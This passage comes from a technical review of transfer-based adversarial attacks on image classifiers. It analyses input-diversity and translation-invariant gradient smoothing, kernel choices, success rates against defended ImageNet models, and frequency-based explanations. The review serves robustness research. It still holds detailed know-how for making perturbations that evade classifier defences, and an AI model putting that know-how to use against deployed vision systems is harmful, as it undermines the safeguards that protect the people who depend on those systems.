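A single surrogate does surprisingly well by comparison. MI-DI-FGSM on Res-152 alone fooled all three defended models more often than MI-FGSM did with six surrogates, including two defended ones. It also did better on Inc-v3, Inc-v4 and IncRes-v2. This may be partly because a pool containing defended models is a poor choice against normally trained targets, as Berdibekov's tests suggested. That cannot explain the result on the defended models, where the six-surrogate attack should have had the advantage.

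Adding input diversity to the attack on six surrogates somewhat lowered its success on the surrogates themselves. With Inc-v3ens3 held out, MI-FGSM fooled the combined surrogates 96.8% of the time and MI-DI-FGSM 92.8%.

### The probability, the number of steps and the step size

Xie and colleagues varied p from 0 to 1 in the six-surrogate attack. As p rose, success on the held-out model increased and success on the surrogates fell. Even a small p greatly increased success on the held-out model while only slightly reducing it on the surrogates. They recommended p = 1 against an entirely new model and a moderate value when the targets might include some of the surrogates.

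As the number of steps rose from 15 to 31, with the step size fixed at 1, DI-FGSM kept improving on both surrogates and held-out models. MI-DI-FGSM also improved, except on the held-out defended models. The gap between the two attacks narrowed as steps were added. We would expect this if momentum helps partly by making the perturbation larger, because extra steps let the perturbation grow without momentum.

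Using smaller steps and more of them, while keeping step size times number of steps equal to ε, raised both attacks' success rates on the surrogate models. On the held-out models, it raised the success rate of MI-DI-FGSM but hardly changed that of DI-FGSM.

### What the 73.0% figure measures

The paper's best-known result is a test based on the 2017 competition. Xie and colleagues rebuilt the top three defences and three of the organisers' baseline models, and attacked all six with the winning entry's eight surrogates, weights and ten steps. For the attacks with random transformations, they set the transformation probability p to 0.4. They reported an average success rate of 73.0% for MI-DI-FGSM, compared with 66.4% for MI-FGSM, their rerun of the winning entry. The entry's official results on the same six models average 64.2%, and they attributed the 2.2-point difference from their rerun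 to the random choice of perturbation budget for each batch.

The average combines two quite different tests, because all three baseline models were also among the surrogates:

| Target | I-FGSM | DI-FGSM | MI-FGSM | MI-DI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL (denoiser) | 14.0 | 22.7 | 14.9 | 20.0 |
| iyswim (resizing and padding) | 35.6 | 58.4 | 45.7 | 69.8 |
| Anil Thomas (several transformations) | 30.9 | 48.0 | 46.6 | 64.4 |
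| Average of the three defences | 26.8 | 43.0 | 35.7 | 51.4 |
| Inc-v3adv | 98.2 | 91.5 | 97.3 | 93.3 |
| IncRes-v2ens | 96.4 | 90.7 | 95.4 | 92.4 |
| Inc-v3 | 99.0 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.9 |
| Average of the three surrogates | 97.9 | 93.2 | 97.1 | 94.5 |

On the three defences that were not surrogates, MI-DI-FGSM averaged 51.4% and MI-FGSM 35.7%. The headline figures therefore overstate how often the attack succeeds without access to the target, but understate the improvement. The reported gain of 6.6 points combines a gain of almost 16 points on these defences with a loss of two to three points on the surrogates.

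Even 51.4% is too high as an estimate of transfer to unseen models, because the attack was optimised against nearly the same defence. The iyswim defence uses IncRes-v2ens, one of the surrogates, as its classifier, and its range of image sizes lies almost entirely within the attack's. The defence's randomness still lowered MI-DI-FGSM's success rate from 92.4% on the bare network to 69.8%, but it lowered MI-FGSM's more, from 95.4% to 45.7%.

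Without iyswim, MI-DI-FGSM has an average success rate of 42% on the remaining two defences, and MI-FGSM has 31%. Xie and colleagues point out that these two defences transform images very differently from their attack. This is true of the denoiser, where the success rate never exceeded 22.7% and adding momentum to DI-FGSM lowered it. It is less true of Anil Thomas's defence, which includes shifting and zooming. The attack also enlarges and moves the image, so it may have benefited from the similarity.

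### Is it data augmentation?

Xie and colleagues took the idea from data augmentation, in which a model trains on randomly resized, cropped or rotated copies of its images so that it does not learn details specific to the originals. If the resizing and padding are treated as part of the network, each transformation gives a slightly different function of the original image, so one surrogate yields 11,439 variants as well as the original network. In the earlier analogy between attacking and training, the surrogates correspond to the training data. Random transformations therefore give the attacker more data, although all the variants share the same parameters.

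The experiment on p, the probability of transforming the input at each step, supports the analogy with data augmentation. Augmentation typically makes a model fit its training data slightly less well but perform better on new data. Similarly, raising p lowered the attack's success on the surrogates but raised it on the held-out model.

Xie and colleagues also proposed a reason why adversarial examples that survive resizing should fool other networks. Networks trained on the same dataset may have similarly shaped decision boundaries, and an example that survives small transformations lies in a region of misclassified images instead of at an isolated point. Other networks are then more likely to make mistakes there too. They left testing this hypothesis to future work. Their experiments show that the examples transfer better but did not measure the shape of the boundaries or the size of the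 regions.

More variety does not always help. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Resized-Diverse-Inputs, Diversity-Ensemble and Region Fitting*, Zou, Pan and colleagues (2021) transformed the image at every step, using frames of 320 to 500 pixels and shrinking the result back to 299. With Inc-v3 as the surrogate, success on six other networks fell as the frame grew, with or without momentum. This is consistent with the analogy to data augmentation, which can also go too far, but it means that the narrow range Xie and colleagues chose matters.

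Zou and colleagues found the opposite trend when they also smoothed the gradient, as the translation-invariant attack does. They noticed that the gradient of a resized and padded image contains horizontal and vertical stripes, and argued that the stripes survive smoothing and preserve information it would otherwise remove. This may explain why the two methods combine well, but it cannot explain the gains that Xie and colleagues measured without smoothing.

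### Surrogates for which resizing hurts

If random transformations work by averaging away details specific to one model, they should help less when the surrogate's gradient has few such details. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) found that these transformations usually reduce transfer from adversarially trained surrogates. They attacked from two ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and the other on multi-step adversarial examples with a budget of 4. Their four targets, all normally trained, were Inception v3, ConvNeXt-B (a newer convolutional network), and the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, which process an image as a set of patches.

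They ran MI-FGSM for ten steps at a budget of 16 on 1,000 images, without transformations and then with p = 1. Their transformation shrinks the image, with a resize rate of 0.9, and pads it back to its original size. The success rates, which count every image including those a target misclassifies anyway, were:

| Target | Normal surrogate, without → with | Adversarially trained surrogate, without → with |
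|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 51.9 → 66.5 | 86.0 → 80.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.9 → 49.2 | 82.3 → 75.5 |
| Swin-B | 40.9 → 54.1 | 68.6 → 55.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3 → 64.6 | 66.9 → 50.7 |
| Average | 44.0 → 58.6 | 76.0 → 65.7 |

The adversarially trained surrogate lost ten points but was still the better one. But a researcher who uses the transformations with such a surrogate will underestimate the attack's strength, and so overestimate the robustness of the model being tested.

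Jiang and Chen also compared ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training budget. With Swin-B as the target, the transformations added 13.0 points for the normally trained network but subtracted 5.5 points at a training budget of 0.5 and 12.5 points at a budget of 2. At a budget of 8, the decrease shrank to 6.6 points. With ViT-B/16 as the target, the decrease was clear only at budgets of 2 and above.

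Their proposed cause is a trade-off between bias and variance. They treat a surrogate's gradient as a signal, which transfers to other models, plus random noise. Averaging over transformed copies reduces the noise, but resizing also turns the signal away from its original direction. Let ρ be the ratio of signal to noise in squared length, c the cosine similarity between the signal before and after resizing, and k the proportion of noise left after resizing and averaging, relative to the proportion of signal left. In their simplified model, the alignment between the attack and the transferable direction is

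without transformations: √(ρ / (1 + ρ))

with transformations: c / √(1 + k/ρ)

The measured ρ is about 1 for the normal ResNet-50 and about 37 for the adversarially trained one. With illustrative values of c = 0.95 and k = 0.2, the transformations raise the normal network's alignment from 0.71 to 0.87 but lower the adversarially trained network's from 0.99 to 0.95. The adversarially trained network has almost no noise to remove, so the distortion from the transformations lowers its alignment.

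Direct measurements partly support this. Jiang and Chen found that averaging over 20 transformed copies left less variance than a single untransformed gradient in all six normally trained networks they examined, but more in eight of nine adversarially trained ones. The change in the gradient's direction and length was about the same size in both groups. The ninth adversarially trained network, a ResNet-50 with a training budget of 8, resembled a normally trained one on both measures but still lost 6.6 points. Real gradients also did not fit the simplified model well, and a threshold based on it predicted the effect correctly for only two of seven new surrogates. Jiang and Chen present the trade-off only as a candidate explanation.

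The size of the effect also depends on the software. In a second attack library with different default settings, the transformations lowered the success of attacks from the same adversarially trained surrogate on Swin-B by only 1.7 points, compared with 13.1 in the main experiment. The direction was more consistent, since the transformations reduced success from that surrogate for all ten attacks tested, although several reductions were too small to distinguish from chance.

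It is unclear how far the result applies when the three defended models are the surrogates. Jiang and Chen's surrogates were adversarially trained on multi-step examples, whereas the three defended models were trained on single-step examples made mostly on other networks. Jiang and Chen also did not test combinations of surrogates. In Xie and colleagues' hold-out test, transformations helped on every target even though at least two of the six surrogates were always defended models, but at least three were normally trained.

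Jiang and Chen tested resizing and shifting separately, using a version that enlarges the image, as Xie and colleagues' does. With adversarially trained surrogates, resizing led to a drop of 9.7 points and shifting to a drop of 2.3. With normally trained surrogates, shifting added 8.5 points and resizing 4.4. Shifting may therefore account for more of the original gain than resizing.

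## Translation-invariant attacks: smoothing the gradient with a kernel

Random resizing and padding moves the image to one random position at each attack step. A year after Xie and colleagues published that method, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) looked for a perturbation that works at every small shift at once, in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*. Yinpeng Dong had also led the 2017 work on momentum, but this paper targeted defended models. Dong and colleagues suspected that these models rely on different parts of the image from undefended ones, so that a perturbation fitted to one surrogate at one exact position would miss those parts.

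### One perturbation for many shifted copies

Let Tᵢⱼ shift an image by i pixels along one axis and j pixels along the other, so that the value at position (a, b) of the shifted copy is the original value at (a − i, b − j). The attacker wants the image x′ that solves

maximise Σ wᵢⱼ J(Tᵢⱼ(x′), y) over i and j from −k to k, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The weight wᵢⱼ sets how much each shift counts, and k is the largest shift. The budget applies to the unshifted image, as in the other attacks.

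The objective is close to that of expectation over transformation. Dong and colleagues note that their method has a different purpose, uses only shifts, and needs the gradient of only one image. Rotation or scaling might also have helped, but they chose shifts because they had a shortcut for computing the gradient over shifts.

Without the shortcut, each attack step would need one gradient for each of the (2k + 1)² shifts. With k = 7, that is 225 gradients per step, or 2,250 for a ten-step attack on one surrogate.

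### From 225 gradients to one

Write G(z) for the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's input, computed at image z. The attacker needs the gradient of the whole weighted sum with respect to the unshifted image x. The derivation has four lines:

∇ₓ Σ wᵢⱼ J(Tᵢⱼ(x), y) = Σ wᵢⱼ ∇ₓJ(Tᵢⱼ(x), y)

= Σ wᵢⱼ T₋ᵢ,₋ⱼ(G(Tᵢⱼ(x)))

≈ Σ wᵢⱼ T₋ᵢ,₋ⱼ(G(x))

= W ∗ G(x)

The first line holds because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The second follows from the chain rule. A pixel at position a in the original sits at a + i in the shifted copy, so its gradient is the entry at a + i in the copy's gradient. Collecting these entries for all pixels shifts the copy's gradient back by i. This is exact except for pixels pushed over the edge of the image, but it still needs a separate gradient for every copy.

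The third line approximates the gradient at each shifted copy, G(Tᵢⱼ(x)), by the gradient at the original image, G(x), so the sum now adds up shifted copies of a single gradient. The fourth line is exact, because a weighted sum of shifted copies is a convolution. The kernel W is a (2k + 1) × (2k + 1) matrix of weights with Wᵢⱼ = w₋ᵢ,₋ⱼ. Each entry of the new gradient is a weighted average of the old entries around it.

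### What the third line assumes

Dong and colleagues justify the approximation by the translation invariance of convolutional networks, which should recognise an object wherever it appears. They acknowledge that real networks are not truly invariant and assume only that the property nearly holds for shifts of up to 10 pixels.

Exact invariance, however, would not give the third line. If J(Tᵢⱼ(x), y) equalled J(x, y) for every image, all terms of the objective would be equal, and maximising their sum would be the ordinary attack. The gradient would move with the image, so shifting it back would return the original gradient and leave nothing to smooth. The third line assumes instead that the gradient stays in place while the image moves. Both assumptions can hold only if the gradient hardly changes from one pixel to the next, in which case the kernel would hardly change it. The convolution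 therefore changes the gradient most where the derivation is weakest.

The supporting experiment is inconclusive. Dong and colleagues shifted 1,000 images by −10 to 10 pixels along each axis, fed them to the four normally trained models and plotted the average loss at each of the 441 positions. The loss surfaces were generally smooth, but the third line is about the gradient, and an average over 1,000 images can hide sharp jumps on individual ones.

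An attacker who distrusts the approximation can compute the extra gradients instead. *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhou, 2025) builds a set of inputs with downsampling and random changes of position, and reports better transfer than earlier attacks based on input transformations. Smoothing can still be a good attack, but the case for it has to rest on its success rates, since the derivation does not explain them.

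### Five pixels

Take a row of five pixel values with the gradient (3, −1, 3, −1, 3) and the kernel (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), and treat anything beyond the ends as zero. The smoothed gradient is

value 1: ½ · 3 + ¼ · (−1) = 1.25

value 2: ¼ · 3 + ½ · (−1) + ¼ · 3 = 1

value 3: ¼ · (−1) + ½ · 3 + ¼ · (−1) = 1

Values 4 and 5 mirror values 2 and 1, so the result is (1.25, 1, 1, 1, 1.25). Without smoothing, FGSM would move the five input values up, down, up, down, up. After smoothing, every sign is positive, so all five move up.

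Smoothing weakens the attack on the surrogate. By the linear approximation, FGSM's pattern raises the surrogate's loss by 3 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 3 = 11 for each unit of ε, while the smoothed pattern raises it by only 3 − 1 + 3 − 1 + 3 = 7. The attacker accepts the smaller increase in the hope that the simpler pattern works on other models.

The size of the perturbation does not change. Each value still moves by the full step, because the attack takes the sign after the smoothing:

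x′ = x + ε · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓJ(x, y))

This is TI-FGSM. The other attacks take the kernel in the same way, with the smoothed gradient in place of the ordinary one. In TI-MI-FGSM the running total becomes

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + (W ∗ ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) / ‖W ∗ ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

TI-DIM smooths the gradient of MI-DI-FGSM in the same way before normalising it. With a 1 × 1 kernel, each of these attacks is identical to its version without smoothing.

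### Three kernels and a discrepancy

Dong and colleagues wanted larger shifts to count for less, so that the perturbation would still work on the unshifted image. They compared three kernels, one of which ignores that principle:

uniform: Wᵢⱼ = 1/(2k + 1)²

linear: Wᵢⱼ proportional to (1 − |i|/(k + 1)) · (1 − |j|/(k + 1))

Gaussian: Wᵢⱼ proportional to exp(−(i² + j²)/(2σ²))

The linear and Gaussian weights are then normalized to sum to 1. The five-pixel example uses the linear kernel with k = 1 along a single axis.

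Dong and colleagues define the Gaussian kernel inconsistently. In both the preprint and the conference version, they give σ = k/√3 and say that this makes the kernel's radius 3σ, but that would require σ = k/3. For a 15 × 15 kernel, k is 7, so σ is 4.0 pixels by the printed formula and 2.3 by the description. At the edge of the kernel, seven pixels from the centre along one axis, the weight is 22% of the central weight with σ = 4.0 and 1% with σ = 2.3.

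Two implementations by other programmers follow the description. Torchattacks, a PyTorch library of attacks, gives its 15 × 15 kernel a radius of three standard deviations and refers users to the relevant part of the paper. *attacker.py*, on GitHub, samples the Gaussian from −3 to 3 standard deviations and smooths each colour channel separately. Neither is Dong and colleagues' own code, so they don't establish which σ produced the published results.

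By default, the TIFGSM attack in Torchattacks takes ten steps at a budget of 8 without momentum and applies input diversity with probability 0.5. It therefore matches neither the one-step TI-FGSM nor TI-DIM, and a success rate reported under the name TIFGSM may come from a different attack.

Dong and colleagues compared the kernels on the 1,000 competition images, with Inc-v3 as the surrogate and eight defences as targets. Averaged over the eight, the success rates in percent were:

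| Attack | No kernel | Uniform | Linear | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 11.8 | 23.5 | 27.5 | 24.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 14.5 | 26.8 | 29.9 | 29.5 |
| MI-DI-FGSM | 19.7 | 29.8 | 40.0 | 41.1 |

Even the uniform kernel doubled FGSM's success rate, so most of FGSM's gain comes from smoothing itself rather than from the choice of kernel. That choice matters more for the strongest attack, where the uniform kernel is ten points behind the linear one. Dong et al. reasonably took this as support for giving larger shifts less weight. But if all three kernels measured 15 × 15, as the Gaussian did, the uniform one also blurred over a wider area. Its weights have a standard deviation of 4.3 pixels along each axis, compared with 3.2 for the linear kernel. A smaller uniform kernel might have done better.

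The FGSM row also separates the effect of a perturbation's direction from that of its size, which the momentum experiments could not do. FGSM moves nearly every value by the full 16 levels with or without a kernel, so the two perturbations have practically the same L2 norm. The whole gain from 11.8% to 24.8% must therefore come from a better choice of which values to raise and which to lower.

Dong and colleagues varied the side of the Gaussian kernel from 1 to 21 pixels and measured the attack's success on five of the eight defences. Success rose at first and levelled off once the kernel exceeded 15 × 15, the size they used from then on. The perturbations also looked smoother as the kernel grew. Because they chose the size using defences they later tested on, their attack had an advantage that an attacker without access to the targets would not have. The flat curve suggests that this advantage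 is slight, since any size from 15 to 21 would have done about as well.

### Eight defences, one surrogate

The eight defences were the three ensemble-adversarially-trained models, the three winners of the 2017 defence track, and two methods of cleaning an image before classification that Guo and colleagues studied in 2018, JPEG compression and total variance minimisation (TVM). JPEG compression stores fine detail coarsely, so it removes part of a small perturbation along with detail that people barely notice. TVM keeps a random selection of pixels and rebuilds the rest as smoothly as it can, which removes small irregularities.

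All attacks had a budget of 16, and the iterative ones took ten steps of 1.6 with μ = 1. The probability of a random transformation was 0.7. Dong and colleagues counted every misclassified image as a success, including any the defence would have got wrong without an attack. This probably adds about two points to the success rate against IncRes-v2ens, judging by its accuracy on clean images in the competition.

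With one surrogate at a time and the 15 × 15 Gaussian kernel, these are the average success rates over the eight defences, without and then with smoothing:

| Surrogate | FGSM | MI-FGSM | MI-DI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3 | 11.8 → 24.8 | 14.5 → 29.5 | 19.7 → 41.1 |
| Inc-v4 | 13.1 → 25.2 | 17.8 → 32.5 | 23.1 → 43.2 |
| IncRes-v2 | 15.1 → 31.3 | 25.6 → 48.7 | 37.3 → 60.6 |
| Res-152 | 14.8 → 31.2 | 20.7 → 35.9 | 34.2 → 52.8 |

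Smoothing helped every attack from every surrogate, by 12 to 23 points on average. It also combined well with random resizing. With Inc-v3 as the surrogate, the kernel alone added 15 points to MI-FGSM and resizing alone added 5, but the two together added almost 27.

IncRes-v2 was the best surrogate by a wide margin. Its TI-DIM examples fooled IncRes-v2ens, which has the same architecture, 59.5% of the time and Inc-v3ens3 61.3% of the time, so the shared architecture does not seem to explain its advantage.

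Smoothing has less of an advantage over resizing in some comparisons. *Spatial-frequency collaborative adversarial example generation method based on class activation mapping* (Shu, Tu and Liu, 2026) used both methods as baselines, with Inc-v3 as the surrogate. Its translation-invariant attack fooled Inc-v3ens3 31.8% of the time and Inc-v3ens4 30.3%, while its random-resizing attack fooled each of them 31.2% of the time. In Dong and colleagues' tests, TI-MI-FGSM led MI-DI-FGSM on the same two models by about 11 points. The relative strength of smoothing and resizing evidently depends on the settings, which may differ between the two studies, but combining the two methods gave a large gain for all four surrogates.

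### Four undefended surrogates

The main test attacked Inc-v3, Inc-v4, IncRes-v2 and Res-152 together, through their equally weighted logits. The success rates in percent were:

| Defence | MI-FGSM | TI-MI-FGSM | MI-DI-FGSM | TI-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3ens3 | 50.5 | 76.4 | 66.0 | 84.8 |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 48.3 | 74.4 | 63.3 | 82.7 |
| IncRes-v2ens | 32.8 | 69.6 | 45.9 | 78.0 |
| TSAIL (denoiser) | 38.6 | 73.3 | 57.7 | 82.6 |
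| iyswim (resizing and padding) | 32.8 | 68.3 | 51.7 | 81.4 |
| Anil Thomas (several transformations) | 43.9 | 71.4 | 63.7 | 83.1 |
| JPEG compression | 67.7 | 77.2 | 82.5 | 83.4 |
| TVM | 50.1 | 72.1 | 64.1 | 79.8 |
| Average | 45.6 | 72.8 | 61.9 | 82.0 |

TI-DIM fooled the eight defences 82% of the time on average. It fooled each of the three defended models at least 78% of the time, whereas no transferred attack in Tramèr and colleagues' tests had exceeded about 14%.

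The table also shows that the defences differ less under TI-DIM, whose success rate ranged only from 78.0% to 84.8%, than under MI-FGSM, whose success rate ranged from 32.8% to 67.7% and made IncRes-v2ens look about twice as robust as JPEG compression. The denoiser, which had held the winning attack of 2017 to a 13.6% success rate, was no harder to fool than the other defences. Smoothing raised the success rate least against JPEG compression, because random resizing had already brought it to 82.5%.

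The attacker needed only four ordinary ImageNet classifiers as surrogates, none of them defended, and no knowledge of how the targets had been defended. This is the most important difference from the earlier hold-out tests, and it removes the objection that the attacker had advance information about the defence. If anything, the three ensemble-adversarially-trained targets had some prior exposure to the attack, since their training had included examples from at least one of the surrogates' architectures.

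The MI-FGSM column also includes a test missing from the 2017 experiments, momentum with only the four normally trained models as surrogates. Its success rates on the three defended models were 8 to 13 points higher than in the 2017 test with six surrogates. The images and the number of steps differ, and single-surrogate rates were also mostly a few points higher in the 2019 tests, but the increase is too large for that to explain all of it. Including defended models among the surrogates was apparently not why the 2017 attack worked, and may even have lowered its success rates.

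Dong and colleagues repeated the tests with a limit on the L2 norm, equivalent to a root-mean-square change of 10 per value. TI-DIM again did best, averaging 62% from the four surrogates, compared with 50% for MI-DI-FGSM. For one-step FGSM, however, smoothing added less than one point (20.9% to 21.8%), compared with almost 15 under the usual budget. The sign function may account for this. Under the usual budget, FGSM moves a value with a tiny gradient as far as one with a large gradient, so a kernel that changes the signs of many weak gradient entries greatly changes the perturbation. An L2 attack hardly moves those values, whatever the sign of their gradient.

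### A smaller kernel for undefended targets

Against normally trained targets, Dong and colleagues switched to a 7 × 7 Gaussian kernel, on the grounds that such models rely on similar regions of the image and need less smoothing. They tested the four usual networks and two older designs, VGG-16, a plain 16-layer convolutional network, and the original version of the 152-layer ResNet (Res-v1-152). They reported better results than the ordinary attacks "in most cases". Leaving out the surrogates themselves, the averages in percent are:

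| Attack | Other three of the four usual models | VGG-16 and Res-v1-152 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 35.3 → 39.0 | 44.2 → 55.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 53.4 → 55.8 | 50.2 → 61.6 |
| MI-DI-FGSM | 74.4 → 74.4 | 61.8 → 72.3 |

On the models that most attack papers target, smoothing added two to four points to the weaker attacks and nothing to the strongest. When transferring from Res-152 to Inc-v4, TI-DIM did four points worse than MI-DI-FGSM. Nearly all the benefit came on VGG-16 and Res-v1-152, two undefended models on which every attack gained 10 to 11 points. Smoothing thus seems to help with targets that differ from the surrogate, whether the difference comes from a defence or something else.

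Smoothing the gradient reduced success rates on the surrogate models only slightly. One-step attacks lost up to 4.5 points on the model they were computed on, as the five-pixel example suggests, while the success rates of iterative attacks changed by no more than about half a point.

These figures all come from the 7 × 7 kernel. Dong and colleagues report no results for the 15 × 15 kernel on normally trained targets, so an attacker who does not know whether the target has a defence cannot tell from their work how much the larger kernel would lower the success rate against an undefended one.

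## Why smoothing works against these defences: attention regions or low frequencies

Smoothing the surrogate's gradient raised the success rate of attacks on defended models by 12 to 23 points but had little effect on attacks against most undefended ones. To explain this difference, Dong and colleagues proposed that defended models base their answers on different regions of the image than undefended models do. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) proposed that adversarial training had made the models robust to fine-grained noise but left them vulnerable to broad, smooth patterns.

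Gradient smoothing was in use before either explanation was proposed. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, describe a targeted attack that won its track in a successor to the 2017 competition. They passed the gradient through a Gaussian filter, hoping to make the perturbation more general, but did not justify this in terms of shifted images. With ten steps and a budget of 32, the filter raised targeted success on NASNet, an undefended network that was not one of their surrogates, from 0.12% to 29.6%. They wrote that the filter's effectiveness was "not well-understood".

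### Different regions of the image

Dong and colleagues begin with class activation maps, which are heat maps of how much each part of an image contributes to a class score. Each is a sum of the network's last feature maps, weighted by their importance for that class. Three normally trained models had similar maps, but those of four defences looked different. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the defences' training data or to the transformations that some defences apply before classification.

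*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* next assumes that a perturbation computed at a single image depends strongly on the regions the surrogate uses and on its gradient at that image. The perturbation should then be less likely to fool a model that uses other regions. Optimising it over many shifted copies of the image should weaken this dependence and so improve transfer, particularly to defended models. The improvement should be smaller between normally trained models, which already use similar regions.

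The attention explanation fits the pattern of results, but the evidence for it is limited. Dong and colleagues show attention maps as an illustration and don't measure how much they differ across many images. The smoothing kernel can also hardly move a perturbation from one region of such a map to another. The last feature map of Inc-v3 is a grid of 8 by 8 cells, so each cell is about 37 pixels wide, whereas a 15 × 15 kernel mixes gradient values at most seven pixels apart along each axis. An attack with signed steps also changes pixel values in every region, including those the surrogate ignores, so smoothing mainly changes the pattern of increases and decreases within each region.

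### What exact shift invariance would imply

The step from shifted copies to a smoothing kernel is the weakest part of the argument, because on a perfectly invariant network the gradient would move with the image. Differentiating J(Tᵢⱼ(x), y) = J(x, y) with respect to x confirms this:

T₋ᵢ,₋ⱼ(G(Tᵢⱼ(x))) = G(x)

Every term in the average over shifts is then the original gradient, and averaging smooths nothing.

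For example, on a row of four pixels whose ends join up, the loss x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₁ stays the same however far the row is rotated. At the image (1, 0, 0, 0) the gradient is (0, 1, 0, 1). Shifting the image one place to the right gives (0, 1, 0, 0), whose gradient is (1, 0, 1, 0), and shifting that gradient back gives (0, 1, 0, 1). The same holds for every shift, so the true average over shifts is (0, 1, 0, 1). Convolving the original gradient with the kernel (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) instead gives 0.5 at every position, which is a different direction.

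Dong and colleagues found that the loss barely changes under small shifts, but this cannot justify the kernel, because the loss of a perfectly invariant network would not change either.

When an image shifts, the gradient of a real network neither follows it exactly nor stays where it was. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) calls it an error to assume that convolutional networks are invariant to shifts. It distinguishes invariance from equivariance, in which internal feature maps shift along with the input. Convolution and pooling are equivariant if they process every position and edge effects are ignored. But most image classifiers have layers that skip positions, which breaks equivariance for many shifts.

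Xiang, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator*, put the approximation on a different footing. They extended the kernel method to rotation and scaling, and instead of shift invariance they assumed that the gradient changes smoothly. If it changes by at most c₁ times the distance between two images, and a transformed image is on average at most c₂ away from the original, then the exact average gradient g₂ and its approximation g₁ satisfy

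‖g₂ − g₁‖₂ ≤ c₁c₂

If both gradients also have a length of at least c₃, their cosine similarity is at least 1 − (c₁c₂)²/(2c₃²).

This avoids the contradiction, because a gradient that hardly changes between an image and its shifted copy stays roughly in place. However, the bound depends on constants that Xiang and colleagues do not estimate. Once c₁c₂ reaches 2c₃, the bound on the cosine similarity is −1, which every pair of vectors satisfies. They also acknowledge that networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, violate the smoothness condition, and they rely on theoretical results that very large networks are nearly smooth. The gradient may not be smooth enough on these classifiers. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests on Inc-v3, one-step and multi-step perturbations had an average cosine similarity of only 0.13, which suggests that the gradient changes direction considerably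 within a budget of 16.

### Averaging over real copies

If smoothing works because it approximates an average over transformed images, computing that average directly should work at least as well. Xiang and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison. They ran expectation over transformation (EOT) with 50 sampled transformations and 50 steps, alongside attacks that use their kernels, all with Inc-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16. These are the success rates in percent on images that were not themselves rotated, scaled or shifted:

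| Attack | Inc-v3 (surrogate) | Inc-v4 | Model with ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100 | 24.8 | 6.3 |
| PGD with kernels | 100 | 40.9 | 18.9 |
| EOT | 82.3 | 50.3 | 10.2 |
| MI-DI-FGSM | 100 | 75.4 | 21.8 |
| MI-DI-FGSM with kernels | 99.9 | 72.6 | 39.2 |

Averaging gradients over actual translated copies of the image doubled PGD's success on the undefended Inc-v4 but added only four percentage points on the defended model. The kernels, which are meant to approximate this average with less computation, tripled PGD's success on the defended model. This suggests that their gain there comes from smoothing the gradient rather than from approximating the average.

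The comparison is confounded because EOT had more steps than PGD, was weaker on the surrogate, and sampled rotations of up to 30 degrees and large changes of scale as well as shifts. The kernel versions also add a second kernel, for rotation and scaling, to the one that Dong and colleagues used. A direct test would average the gradient over the 225 shifts of the original method and compare the result with the convolution.

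### Frequencies in an image

The other explanation depends on frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes across an image. A sky that fades from light to dark over hundreds of pixels has low frequency, while grass or fabric, whose brightness rises and falls every few pixels, has high frequency. Any image is a sum of patterns of different frequencies, and the discrete cosine transform (DCT) computes how much of each it contains.

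For an image X of d by d pixels, the version that Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) use in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* is

V(j₁, j₂) = N(j₁)N(j₂) Σ X(i₁, i₂) cos[π(i₁ + ½)j₁/d] cos[π(i₂ + ½)j₂/d]

summed over all pixels, with j₁ and j₂ running from 0 to d − 1. Each coefficient V(j₁, j₂) is the amount of one wave pattern, and larger values of j mean faster waves. The constants N, which are √(1/d) for j = 0 and √(2/d) otherwise, keep the total squared length the same. No information is lost, so an inverse transform rebuilds the image from its coefficients.

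For two pixels, a and b, the transform gives (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The values 100 and 104 become 144.2 and −2.8, so nearly all the energy is in the low-frequency coefficient, as is typical of natural images. An attacker with a budget of 16 could change the pixels to 116 and 88, which leaves the low coefficient unchanged and moves the high one to 19.8. Changing them to 116 and 120 instead raises the low coefficient to 166.9 and leaves the high one at −2.8. Both perturbations have the same L∞ and L2 norms.

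A smoothing kernel is a low-pass filter, so it weakens high frequencies more than low ones. The kernel (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) multiplies a wave that repeats every p pixels by ½ + ½cos(2π/p). This factor is 1 for a constant, ½ for p = 4 and 0 for p = 2. The gradient (3, −1, 3, −1, 3) from the five-pixel example is a constant 1 plus an alternating pattern of size 2. Away from the ends, the kernel removes the alternating pattern and leaves the constant.

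A Gaussian kernel with standard deviation σ multiplies the amplitude of a wave that repeats every p pixels by approximately exp(−2π²σ²/p²). With σ = 2.3, a wave that repeats every 12 pixels loses about half its amplitude, and one that repeats every 6 pixels loses about 95%. The translation-invariant attack's kernel therefore removes most of the fine detail in the surrogate's gradient, whether or not invariance to shifts explains why the attack transfers. The sign step then restores some sharp edges, so the final perturbation is not purely low-frequency.

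### Keeping one band at a time

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker wanted to know whether smooth perturbations work because they are smooth or because the attacker searches a smaller space. They restricted the perturbation δ to a chosen set of frequencies by taking its DCT, setting all other coefficients to zero and transforming back. If P stands for these three operations, the attacker follows the gradient

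∇_δ J(x + P(δ), y) = P(∇ₓJ(x + P(δ), y))

The equality holds because P is a symmetric linear operation. So the mask filters the gradient much as the kernel does, but with a sharp cut-off.

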